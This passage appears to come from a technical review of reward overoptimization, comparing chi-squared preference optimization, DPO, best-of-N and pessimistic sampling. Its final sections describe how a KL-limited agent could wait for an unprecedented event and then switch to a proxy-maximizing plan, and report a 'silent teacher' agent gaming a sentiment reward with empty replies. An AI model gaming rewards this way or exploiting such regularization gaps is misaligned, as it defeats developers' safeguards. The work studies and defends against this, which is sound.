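Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt, four possible answers and n = 100 comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe answer 50% of the time, a useless one 49% of the time, and each of two rare answers 0.5% of the time. One rare answer is excellent and the other is bad, but the reward class contains two functions that disagree about which one is excellent.

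The 100 comparisons contain 200 answers, and the chance that neither rare answer appears among them is about 13%. If neither does, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and training may produce the wrong one. The resulting policies at β = 0.05 are as follows.

| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5% | 94.9% |
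| Rare and excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Rare and bad | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 5.1% |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 49% | about 0% | 0.03% |

DPO and χPO learned the same wrong reward from the same data. DPO's average true reward is 0.002, well below the reference's 0.255, while χPO's is 0.474.

In the same example, χPO does worse than DPO if training settles on the correct reward function instead. DPO then gives the excellent answer 99.5% of the time and averages 0.998, while χPO averages only 0.525. If the two outcomes are equally likely, both methods average about 0.50. χPO's advantage here is a better worst case, because neither method could have learned from the data which rare answer was the good one.

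In this example, DPO makes every answer in the dataset less likely, including the safe answer that annotators preferred, because probability moves to an answer that no annotator has judged. χPO raises the safe answer's probability from 50% to 95%. Several groups have also seen DPO lower the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses in real training.

A larger β would help DPO, but only up to a point. With the wrong reward, DPO gives the safe answer at most 83% of the time, at β = 0.22, while χPO gives it about 96% of the time at β = 0.07. To show that no β is good enough for DPO in general, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt, on which one answer is only slightly better than the rest. If β is large enough to keep the bad answer to the first prompt below about half, DPO chooses the better answer to the second at most two-thirds of the time. In this construction,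 DPO's worst-case loss shrinks no faster than 1/ln n, where n is the number of comparisons, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n. Halving the loss takes four times as many comparisons with χPO, but with DPO it can take the square of the original number.

### The dispute over adding a supervised loss

In 2024, three groups proposed making DPO pessimistic more simply, by adding a supervised fine-tuning loss that rewards the policy for keeping the reference's responses likely. The combination, DPO+SFT, has its own single-policy guarantee, but the proof requires the class of reward functions to be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. The set of functions that a neural network with a fixed architecture can represent is not generally convex.

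Huang and colleagues prove that DPO+SFT can fail without convexity, whatever the weight on the supervised loss. Their counterexample is the two-prompt problem above. When neither rare answer appears in the data, the two candidate policies fit the comparisons equally well. They also have the same supervised loss, because the reference gives both rare answers the same probability, so training may still pick the wrong policy.

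Convexity would solve the problem in this example. The average of the two reward functions gives the safe, excellent and bad answers a reward of 0.5 each and fits the observed comparisons just as well. The supervised loss is lower for the corresponding policy because that policy stays much closer to the reference. At β = 0.05, it gives the safe answer 98% of the time and each rare answer 1% of the time.

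The original guarantee for DPO+SFT is correct for convex classes, but it doesn't cover neural networks. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also lists it as applying only to convex classes. The counterexample is a worst case with two candidate policies and an unlucky tie, so it doesn't show that DPO+SFT usually fails in practice.

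### Experiments on language models

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a dataset for training models to summarize online posts. They started from Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, after supervised training on the task. They used GPT-4o to judge how often each trained model's summaries beat a baseline. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

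| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

DPO and χPO perform about equally well at the standard setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one epoch, which also gives each method its best result in the table. When developers train for longer or use too small a β, DPO collapses, while χPO stays near or above 50%. The experiment therefore supports χPO as a safeguard against bad settings, rather than as a way to get better summaries from a well-tuned run.

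Comparing the methods at equal β somewhat favors χPO, because χPO adds a second penalty to DPO's KL term, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference in KL. Matching the two methods on KL divergence might be fairer, but their best results across all β would still be nearly tied. Longer training can also hurt χPO, whose win rate at β = 0.05 fell by eight percentage points between the second and fourth epochs.

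A developer could try to get the same protection by stopping DPO early, but it is hard to know when to stop. In the summarization test, DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch. Barla and colleagues saw DPO's win rate rise and then drop on all the base models they tried, and stopping at the best validation loss didn't select the best version.

The experiment used one small model on one summarization task, so it doesn't show how the method behaves on long answers, code or multi-step tasks. It also doesn't test whether the method protects against rare and harmful behavior, because the judge only compared summaries.

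Barla and colleagues provide an outside test of chi-squared preference optimization on larger models, though they designed a competing method, PEPO. They trained on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, and measured how often the trained model beat its starting version on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of instructions.

| Starting model | χPO | DPO+SFT | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 70.7 ± 1.6% | 69.7 ± 1.6% | 76.1 ± 1.5% |
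| Mistral-7B | 82.8 ± 1.3% | 72.4 ± 1.6% | 87.2 ± 1.2% |

χPO clearly improved both models. It beat DPO+SFT by ten percentage points on Mistral, but only by one on Llama, which is within the margin of error. These results don't replicate the comparison with plain DPO, however. They are also each method's best epoch, which hides the decline from overtraining that χPO is meant to prevent.

### Comparisons from other models

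The UltraFeedback test also violates one of χPO's assumptions, because its responses come from various language models, including GPT-4, rather than from the model that Barla and colleagues were training. The chi-squared penalty therefore measures distance from the reference model instead of from the distribution that produced the responses. If a response is common under the reference but absent from the comparisons, the penalty does little to stop χPO from making it more likely, even though no annotator has judged anything like it. Developers often use such data because it is readily available.

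Correcting the penalty would require the probabilities that the original models gave to their responses, which companies with proprietary models generally don't publish. PEPO doesn't need them. It splits the comparisons into separate subsets, trains a DPO-style model on each, and combines the models by taking, for each response, the lowest (suitably adjusted) probability that any of them gives it. A response is likely under the combination only if it is likely under every model. The developer can sample from the combination by drawing a response from one model and accepting it with a probability that is lower when the other models give that response less probability.

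Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for PEPO that doesn't require knowing where the responses came from. But the proof covers only a *tabular* setting, where the method learns about each prompt and response separately, and the bound on the required data grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. Even for 1,000 prompts and 1,000 responses, the theorem requires more than 80 models at 95% confidence, whereas two or three were enough in the experiments. Adding models sometimes made the results worse, because each had less data to learn from.

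PEPO also generates responses more slowly than a single model, especially when its members disagree. Barla and colleagues suggest treating this slowdown as a warning and having the system reply that it doesn't know if it finds no acceptable response within a set number of attempts.

### When preferences don't come from a reward

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if people usually prefer A to B and B to C, they must usually prefer A to C. Real groups of annotators may not behave this way, for instance because they care about different qualities, and there may then be no reward function to learn.

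One alternative aim is a *minimax winner*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy concentrability isn't enough to find one. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences. In both, some minimax winner has a density ratio of at most 2 for every response. Yet any learning algorithm, given any number of comparisons, has an expected error of at least 1/8 on at least one of the problems, where error measures how badly another policy can beat the learned one.

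Whether a policy is a winner depends on the policies it is compared against. If annotators have only compared answers A and B, their choices may not show how either would do against C. A dataset can therefore cover the winning policy well and still lack the comparisons needed to prove that it wins.

A version of χPO that repeatedly trains against its own current policy has a weaker guarantee. The guarantee requires the reference policy to cover a nearly best challenger to each policy, which is more than covering the winner alone but less than covering every possible policy. Developers have no obvious way to check this from the comparisons.

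### Private and corrupted labels

Even if annotators follow a reward function, their recorded choices may be wrong. An attacker might change some labels, or a developer might randomize them to protect the annotators' privacy. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps χPO's link function but replaces its logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The logarithmic loss grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a preference that the label contradicts. If the model is 99.9% sure of a preference and the label is flipped, the logarithmic loss is 6.9. The squared loss never exceeds 1, so a single bad label has less influence.

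For privacy, each label is kept or flipped at random before the developer sees it. With a privacy parameter of 1, the chance of a flip is 27%. Writing the two possible labels as +1 and −1, this shrinks the average label by a factor of 2.16, so Square χPO multiplies the labels it receives by 2.16 to recover the right average. (Smaller values of the parameter give more privacy and require a larger correction.)

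Zhou and colleagues show that this method keeps χPO's single-policy guarantee, with an additional error from the noise or corruption. They also find that corruption does more damage if it happens after the randomization. If an attacker changes labels first, the random flips shrink the attack's effect and the correction restores it to its original size, but if the attacker changes labels afterwards, the correction multiplies the effect by 2.16. The results are theoretical and, like χPO's, assume that the responses come from the reference.

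### Adding ratings to comparisons

The factor e^(2R) in χPO's guarantee arises because comparisons show which response is better but reveal little about how much better. Viano and colleagues study datasets that also include a rating for each response, often from another language model. One of their methods fits the comparisons and the differences in ratings together. If the rating errors are independent and normally distributed, the amount of data it needs no longer grows exponentially with the reward range.

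Their main theorems still involve all-policy concentrability. They can replace it with single-policy concentrability by adding a chi-squared term, but the proof for one of their two main methods also requires the responses to come from the reference policy. On language models, they tested only versions with the KL penalty and no chi-squared term. These did well against other DPO-style methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the experiments don't show whether ratings and a chi-squared penalty work well together.

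## Chi-squared regularization when choosing among sampled answers

χPO builds the chi-squared penalty into training. A developer can also apply the penalty later, each time the model answers a prompt, by sampling several answers from the reference and choosing which one to return. This leaves the model's weights alone, so it works even with a model that the developer can only query.

### Best-of-N and its cap

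The usual method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. An answer must be drawn to be returned, and the chance of drawing it in N attempts is at most N times its reference probability, so the density ratio never exceeds N. With N = 1,000, a one-in-a-million behavior appears at most 0.1% of the time, however much the reward model overestimates its reward.

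Raising N makes the sample more likely to contain a good answer, but it also loosens the cap. Suppose half of the reference's answers are correct, and the reward model ranks correct answers above wrong ones, except that one answer in 1,000 is wrong and gets the top score. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer 98.9% of the time at N = 10, 90% at N = 100, 37% at N = 1,000 and under 0.1% at N = 8,192.

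The best N depends on the prompt. If the overrated answer appears once in 20 samples instead, the best N is 4, which gives 77% accuracy. Raising N to 10 lowers accuracy to 60%. A developer who doesn't know how often such answers occur can't tell at which N accuracy starts to fall.

The possible benefit also grows slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 2026 paper on pessimism in best-of-N sampling, considers true rewards that are normally distributed under the reference. Even with a perfect reward model, the expected gain then grows only like √(2 ln N). Going from 1,000 answers to a million raises the best answer's expected reward from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, but makes the cap on the density ratio a thousand times looser.

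### A limit on every selection method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how well any method of this kind can do. The group includes several of χPO's authors. They measure the reward model's quality on the reference's own answers to a given prompt:

ε² = E_ref[(learned reward − true reward)²]

A method may draw any number of answers and use each one's score and reference probability, but it has no access to the true reward. Its *regret* is the average true reward of some comparison policy π* minus its own.

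They prove that no method can guarantee a regret below

¼ · √(C^π* · ε²)

where C^π* is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy. More precisely, for any method and any achievable coverage level of 16 or more, they construct a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε, and a comparison policy within that coverage level, such that the method loses at least this much.

In this construction, the reward model gives every answer the same score. If the method moves far from the reference, the true reward may be low on the answers it favors, and the reference would have done better. If the method stays close, the true reward may be high on rare answers that it seldom chooses. More samples don't help, because they don't show which case applies.

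The limit matters most for rare answers. An answer with reference probability p adds only p times its squared error to ε², so the reward model can be wrong about it by as much as ε/√p. With ε = 0.01, the error can reach 0.1 on a one-in-100 answer and 1 on a one-in-10,000 answer. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the score of any answer rarer than that could be completely wrong.

If the comparison policy always gives an answer that the reference produces one time in a million, the reward model's ε would have to be 0.0004 to lower the limit on regret to 0.1. However, coverage depends on the total probability of the good answers. If a thousand correct proofs together make up 1% of the reference's output, a policy that chooses among them in proportion to their reference probabilities has a coverage coefficient of only 100.

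This limit is the worst case when only the reward model's average error is known. It disappears for a proof checker that never errs, because ε is then zero. Results may also be much better than the formula suggests if the reward model's errors are mostly on common answers.

### What best-of-N guarantees

Let R be the largest possible reward. Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

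R · C^π* · ln(R/ε)/N + √N · ε

The first term accounts for the risk that the sample contains nothing as good as the comparison policy's answers, and it falls as N grows. The second accounts for the risk of choosing an overrated answer. It comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound that also underlies χPO, applied with the fact that the coverage coefficient of best-of-N is at most N.

With the best N, the bound shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, while the general limit shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model a thousand times more accurate therefore lowers the general limit a thousandfold but the best-of-N bound only about a hundredfold. A better proof wouldn't close this gap, because for every choice of N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with good coverage on which best-of-N loses at least as much as this bound, up to logarithmic factors.

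Best-of-N does better if the comparison policy has a small maximum density ratio as well as a small average one. The bound for best-of-N then has nearly the same form as the limit, except that it has an extra logarithm and uses the maximum ratio instead of the coverage coefficient.

The two ratios can differ greatly. If a policy gives an answer 0.1% of the time that the reference gives one time in a million, and otherwise follows the reference, its maximum ratio is 1,000 but its average ratio is only about 2. The two are equal when answers are simply right or wrong and the comparison policy is the reference restricted to correct answers. If half of the reference's answers are correct, this policy doubles the probability of each correct answer, so both ratios are 2.

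### How InferenceTimePessimism works

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses one setting for the strength of the penalty, β, and another for the number of samples, N. It aims to sample from the chi-squared solution given earlier, which can be written as

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · max{0, (r(x,a) − λ)/β}

The threshold λ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and answers scoring below it get a multiplier of zero. (If every answer scores above the threshold, λ equals the average score minus β.)

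The method approximates this policy in three steps:

1. Draw N answers from the reference and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the multipliers average 1 over the sample. Sorting the scores and trying each possible cutoff in turn does this quickly.
3. Draw new answers one at a time. Accept each with probability (r − λ)/(R − λ), or zero if its score is below λ, and return the first one accepted. If none of N answers passes, return one more draw from the reference without checking it.

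The acceptance step makes an answer's chance of being returned proportional to its multiplier. The method uses only the scores, so the developer doesn't need the reference's probabilities. It also avoids the very large density ratios that can make a chi-squared term unstable in training.

Suppose the first step produces five different answers with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the maximum reward is 1 and β is 0.2. The average score is 0.5, so the first candidate for λ is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. That is above the lowest score, so this answer drops out. Recomputing with the other four gives

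λ = [(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4)/5 − 0.2]/(4/5) = 0.35

If each answer has a reference probability of 20%, the results are as follows.

| Score | Multiplier | Chance of acceptance when drawn | Probability under the target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.75 | 85% | 55% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 38% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 23% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 8% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Best-of-five would return the first answer whenever it appeared. The pessimistic method accepts about 31% of draws here, so it rejects all five new draws 16% of the time. With thirteen draws, the chance that it rejects all of them falls below 1%.

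The protection against outliers is clearer in a larger sample, such as 1,000 answers where one scores 0.9 and the rest are split evenly among the four lower scores. Best-of-1,000 returns the outlier. The chi-squared rule with β = 0.2 multiplies the outlier's 0.1% probability by about 3.3, to 0.33%. With β = 0.05, the chi-squared rule chooses it 0.9% of the time, and the KL solution chooses it 58% of the time.

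Sampling from the linear rule also takes fewer draws. The expected number of draws before acceptance is (R − λ)/β, which is at most 21 when R = 1, β = 0.05 and no score is negative. Simulating the KL solution in the same way can take on the order of e^(R/β) draws, which is about 485 million for the same R and β. But InferenceTimePessimism still needs the first N samples to estimate λ.

### Regret, compute and "scaling-monotonic"

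For a sufficiently large N, Huang and colleagues bound the method's regret by a constant times

√(C^π* · ε²) + β · C^π* + ε²/β

The last two terms reflect the tradeoff between penalizing a good policy and trusting a flawed reward. Setting β to ε/√C^π* balances them and makes the whole bound proportional to √(C^π* · ε²). No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

With ε = 0.01, rewards between 0 and 1, and a comparison policy whose coverage coefficient is 4, the bound is 0.02 for InferenceTimePessimism and 0.12 for best-of-N with the optimal N, ignoring constant factors. If the comparison policy's maximum density ratio is also 4, the best-of-N bound falls to 0.04.

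Before a logarithmic factor and a constant, the best β requires about R · √C^π*/ε samples, which is 200 in this example. Huang and colleagues prove that, on some problems, any method needs on the order of 1/ε samples to reach the best possible regret. Best-of-N needs fewer, on the order of 1/ε^(2/3), to reach its weaker guarantee.

They call InferenceTimePessimism *scaling-monotonic* because, for a fixed β, the regret bound holds for every sufficiently large N. A developer can therefore draw as many samples as the budget allows without risking the unlimited deterioration of best-of-N. The term is slightly misleading, since the theorem guarantees only a minimum level of performance, and performance that starts out above that level can still fall as N grows.

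As with χPO, the developer doesn't know the best β, which here depends on the reward model's error as well as on coverage.

### Experiments with math and science questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, 512 harder problems from MATH, and multiple-choice college math and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 answers per question and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them.

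On GSM8K with OASST, a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism with a tuned β kept rising. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy at N = 8,192 relative to the reference, with standard errors, for OASST and the larger ARMO reward model.

| Reference model | Pessimism, OASST | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimism, ARMO | Best-of-N, ARMO |
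|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | +0.9 ± 0.9 | −5.6 ± 1.1 | +12.4 ± 0.9 | +13.1 ± 1.0 |
| Phi-3-Small | +0.3 ± 0.9 | −3.1 ± 1.2 | +4.8 ± 0.8 | +5.9 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-3-3B | +5.2 ± 1.3 | −4.4 ± 1.9 | +29.7 ± 1.2 | +30.5 ± 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.2 ± 1.8 | −12.1 ± 2.0 | +53.2 ± 1.8 | +63.7 ± 1.8 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N made all four models worse, while the pessimistic method barely changed the two Phi models and modestly improved the other two. With the better reward model, best-of-N did at least as well as the pessimistic method, and clearly better for Mistral.

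Mistral's results on MATH were similar. With OASST, accuracy rose by 10% under pessimism and fell by 20% under best-of-N. With ARMO, it rose by 91% under pessimism and 102% under best-of-N, a difference within the margin of error. On MMLU, which had only about 200 questions, the results were mostly too noisy to distinguish the methods.

These comparisons favor pessimism because Huang and colleagues tuned β but fixed N at 8,192. They report that best-of-N performs about as well when N is properly tuned. They attribute this to the right-or-wrong scoring in all three tasks, which makes the average and maximum density ratios of the ideal policy equal. They expect a larger difference on finer measures of quality, such as whether each step of a proof is correct, but a small trial with open-ended instructions was too noisy to show one.

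The experiments support InferenceTimePessimism as protection against a weak reward model or a badly chosen N. The method was less prone to overoptimization than best-of-N across a range of β values, but tuning β still mattered. Since the tests measured only correctness, they provide no direct evidence about rare and harmful answers.

### The case for being less pessimistic

The Mistral result with ARMO shows that pessimism can fail to take advantage of a good reward model. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K question on which ARMO's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a correct one. In that case, the right approach is to draw more answers and take the one ARMO scores highest.

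Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of pessimism depends on the distribution of scores for each prompt. They rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and model the chance that an answer scores within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). Only one answer in 10 billion scores above 0.9 when κ is 0.1, but 79% do when κ is 10. They call the first kind of distribution *light-tailed* and the second *heavy-tailed*. Kwa and colleagues instead use "heavy-tailed" for reward errors that can be enormous.

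They compare regret bounds for the KL solution and a linear rule at the same β. In the heavy-tailed limit, the part of the bound that reflects reward error grows like 1/β² under KL as β shrinks, but stays bounded under the linear rule. In the light-tailed limit, the leading terms are the same, but KL gains slightly more reward because it favors rare high scores more strongly. They conclude that heavy tails call for pessimism and light tails for optimism.

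Their method, Best-of-Tails, estimates κ from the top √N scores in the sample. The estimate is the average logarithm of how much closer these scores are to the maximum than the next score down. It then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

and gives each sampled answer a weight of

[1 + (α − 1) · r/β]^(1/(α−1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes exponential in the score, as in the KL solution. At α = 1.5 it is quadratic, and at α = 2 it is linear. In the main experiments, κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts, so half the prompts get an α below 1.5 and half get one above.

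Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on the same three question sets with Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B, using four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. They also tested it on open-ended instructions, with another reward model as the judge. They report that best-of-N often declined at large N and the pessimistic method leveled off early, while Best-of-Tails reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic method without declining. Its advantage varied across settings. It beat all the alternatives on MATH with Mistral and the Gemma reward model, but only matched best-of-N on MMLU with Llama and the Llama reward model.

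The comparison may overstate how much pessimism hurts performance, because its formula for InferenceTimePessimism omits the threshold λ. The formula weights answers linearly and then divides by the total, so in the five-answer example it gives the top answer a probability of at most 36%, however small β is. Huang and colleagues' rule gives that answer 55% at β = 0.2 and 100% at β = 0.05. Some of the early leveling-off could therefore come from the simplified formula.

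A more basic difficulty is that the tail estimate is computed from the scores alone, so it can't show whether they are right. A rare high score makes the tail look light whether it belongs to an outstanding answer or to an exploit. In the earlier sample of 1,000 answers with one outlier, the estimated κ is 0.045. With κ₀ = 0.1, a value that Hsu and colleagues use in one of their illustrations, α is 1.31, closer to KL than to the linear rule. Even so, at β = 0.01 the outlier's probability is only about 0.75%, whereas the KL solution would choose it almost every time. The intermediate weights keep much of the protection in this case, but the theory doesn't guarantee this in general.

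Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples and misleading when the scores form several clusters, and that the formula for α is a heuristic. A developer could instead test directly whether to trust the reward model more by checking the highest-scoring answers against human judgments or a reliable verifier.

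## What stronger divergences leave open when the reference is a learned imitation

Caps and chi-squared penalties limit how far a policy can move from its reference. When the reference is a model that learned to imitate trustworthy people, how well this limit protects depends on how accurately the model imitates them. An ordinary imitator may misjudge a rare action because it has too little data or too few parameters. Cohen and colleagues (UAI 2025) prove that the problem remains even for an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power.

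### Hypotheses that the data can't reject

The imitator is Bayesian. It combines many candidate models of the demonstrators, each of which gives probabilities for the next action after any history. Models that gave higher probability to what the demonstrators did gain weight relative to the others. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

The candidates come from *Solomonoff induction*, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), which favors simple explanations. A program 20 bits longer than another starts with about a millionth of its weight.

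Suppose the demonstrators have handled 10,000 requests, all of them carefully. A program that maximizes the proxy reward on every request would soon lose almost all its weight. But a switching program, which acts carefully for 10,000 requests and maximizes the proxy reward from then on, has so far predicted the demonstrators exactly as well as a program that is always careful. Its weight is lower only because it is longer.

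### The theorem and its proof

Cohen and colleagues call an event *unprecedented* if it hasn't happened before in the agent's history. They prove that once an unprecedented event E occurs, some policy earns nearly the highest possible expected proxy reward while its KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining future, stays below

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. U is the objective, u is a target that determines when the search for a plan can stop, and d is a constant for the code that joins the parts. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

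The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program s that the imitator considers. Write a modified program that runs s until E occurs, then searches for a plan that meets the target and follows it.
2. The modified program is less than Δ bits longer than s, so it starts with more than 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.
3. Until E occurs, the two programs make identical predictions. The demonstrations therefore can't change the ratio of their weights.
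4. Do the same for every program. The original weights add up to 1, so the modified programs together have a weight of more than 2^(−Δ).
5. After E, all the modified programs follow the same plan. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions more than 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the plan gives it.
6. The logarithm of the density ratio is then below Δ bits for every sequence, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

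(In 2024, Cohen and colleagues stated the bound with the sum divided by log 2. In nats, that is about twice as loose as the proof allows, so the figures here follow the proof.)

The bound doesn't depend on the demonstrators' real policy, so safer demonstrators wouldn't improve it. Collecting more demonstrations before E doesn't help either, because the modified programs predict those equally well. Demonstrations collected after E would be evidence against those programs, but other simple events will still be unprecedented. For example, the trillionth time step is far off, but 10¹² takes only a few symbols to write. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

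If the objective doesn't require urgent action, the agent can also wait for such an event. It uses none of its KL budget while it copies the imitator exactly, so the whole budget is still available when the event arrives.

### Why the agent pays only once

The bound covers the whole future because the imitator updates on the agent's own actions. Suppose the switching programs have a combined weight of 2^(−20), and all the other programs give each action in the plan a probability of 1%. After three such actions, the switching programs have about half the weight, and after four they have 99%. By then the imitator gives a high probability to the plan continuing. The first four actions therefore account for nearly all of the 13.9 nats, and the rest of the episode adds almost nothing, whether it lasts a hundred steps or a million.

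The theorem doesn't give a value for Δ, which could be large. If the event, the objective and a planning routine took 1,000 bytes to describe, Δ would be 8,000 bits, or about 5,500 nats, and the theorem would give no reason to worry about a total budget of 20 nats. However, an allowance of 0.1 nats per token would add up to that much after about 55,000 tokens. A policy can also be harmful without being nearly optimal, and a cruder exploit may have a much shorter description.

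### Distances from the reference don't add up

A small KL divergence from the imitator doesn't keep the agent near the demonstrators, because KL violates the triangle inequality. Suppose the demonstrators choose an action with probability 10^(−100) and the imitator chooses it with probability 10^(−6). The demonstrators' KL divergence from the imitator is about a millionth of a nat. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the imitator but 230 nats from the demonstrators.

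### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also looked for this kind of failure in a real language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the base version of Mixtral, an open language model, played the student. The same base model was also the reference policy. Each time the student replied, the agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 that depended on a small sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the reply was. Each episode ended after 256 tokens.

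They first tried a fixed KL penalty per token but couldn't find a setting that worked. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a policy that couldn't exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and gradually raised that budget to 10 or 20 nats during training. The trainable part of this policy was a single layer that took Mixtral's internal activations as input, so the agent was not a powerful learner.

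With 20 nats, the agent learned to give empty replies. The student then tended to reply with nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. This increases the total reward because shorter exchanges leave room for more of them. If an ordinary exchange took 40 tokens and scored 0.9, an episode would fit six, for a total of 5.4. If an empty exchange took eight tokens, an episode would fit 32, for a total of 16. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies.

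The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. Once the pattern was established, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing or for making every reply empty, but the agent still used almost all of it to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts from the different policies. The table shows how often it chose the more heavily optimized one, with 95% confidence intervals.

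| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3 ± 3.6% | 4.0 ± 2.2% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3 ± 4.1% | 29.0 ± 5.1% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 ± 4.3% | 14.3 ± 4.0% |

Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, 10-nat budget. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The 10-nat results therefore describe only runs in which optimization succeeded.

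They also continued training with episodes of 512 tokens and the same total budgets, which halved the KL allowance per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget. If KL per token were the right measure of safety, the teacher should have become more normal.

### What the experiment supports

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents had moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral. A policy that always does something to which the reference gives a probability of one in 22,000 has a KL divergence of 10 nats from that reference. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this sort has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, for instance when a student says they didn't want to be a bother. They infer that the agents 10 nats from Mixtral were more than 10 nats from the process that produced its training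 data. This is a reasonable guess, but they couldn't measure that divergence.

The experiment doesn't test every step of the theorem. In the theorem, the bad policy is simple because a short program can specify "maximize this objective". Silence also has a short description, but it would have one whatever the reward was. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between high reward and simplicity, and that both the base model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly. They did observe that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into a simple, unusual pattern for a small initial penalty, after which the imitator's own predictions help continue the pattern.

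Cohen and colleagues accept that the main limitation of their negative result is its reliance on Solomonoff induction, which isn't computable and, unlike real neural networks, weighs every possible program. But they argue that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should make people wary of learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded.

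That answer suggests that better imitation alone won't solve the problem. It doesn't show how much probability any current model assigns to a harmful switch. A network may be unable to represent some switches, or it may assign others far more probability than an ideal reasoner would. The silent teacher is evidence that one trained model assigns a fair amount of probability to at least one simple, undesirable pattern.

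### Total variation does worse

Total variation distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which KL does not, but limiting it has a drawback: only actions that are optimal for the proxy reward gain probability.

To see why, suppose the policy makes a suboptimal course of action more likely than the reference does. Moving a little of that extra probability to an optimal course would earn more reward without increasing the distance, so the policy wasn't the best one within the limit. With a limit of 0.1, the agent could follow the reference in 90% of episodes and pursue the proxy-optimal plan in the other 10%, even if the reference would never begin that plan.

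### What a ratio cap changes

Cohen and colleagues' proof has a direct consequence for density-ratio caps and chi-squared penalties, though they don't analyze either. The imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the bad plan gives it. The plan's density ratio is therefore at most 2^Δ for any sequence, so its coverage coefficient is also at most 2^Δ and its chi-squared divergence is at most (2^Δ − 1)/2.

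For Δ = 20 bits, the bad plan adds at most 13.9 nats to the KL divergence, but its density ratio can be about a million. The next table shows how often an agent could switch to the plan under two limits on the whole episode if the imitator gives the switch a probability of exactly 2^(−Δ).

| Δ | KL cost of always switching | Density ratio | Highest frequency with a KL limit of 10 nats | Highest frequency with a ratio cap of 100 |
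|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 nats | 1,024 | 100% | about 1 in 10 |
| 20 bits | 13.9 nats | 1.05 million | 76% | about 1 in 10,500 |
| 40 bits | 27.7 nats | 1.1 trillion | 38% | about 1 in 11 billion |
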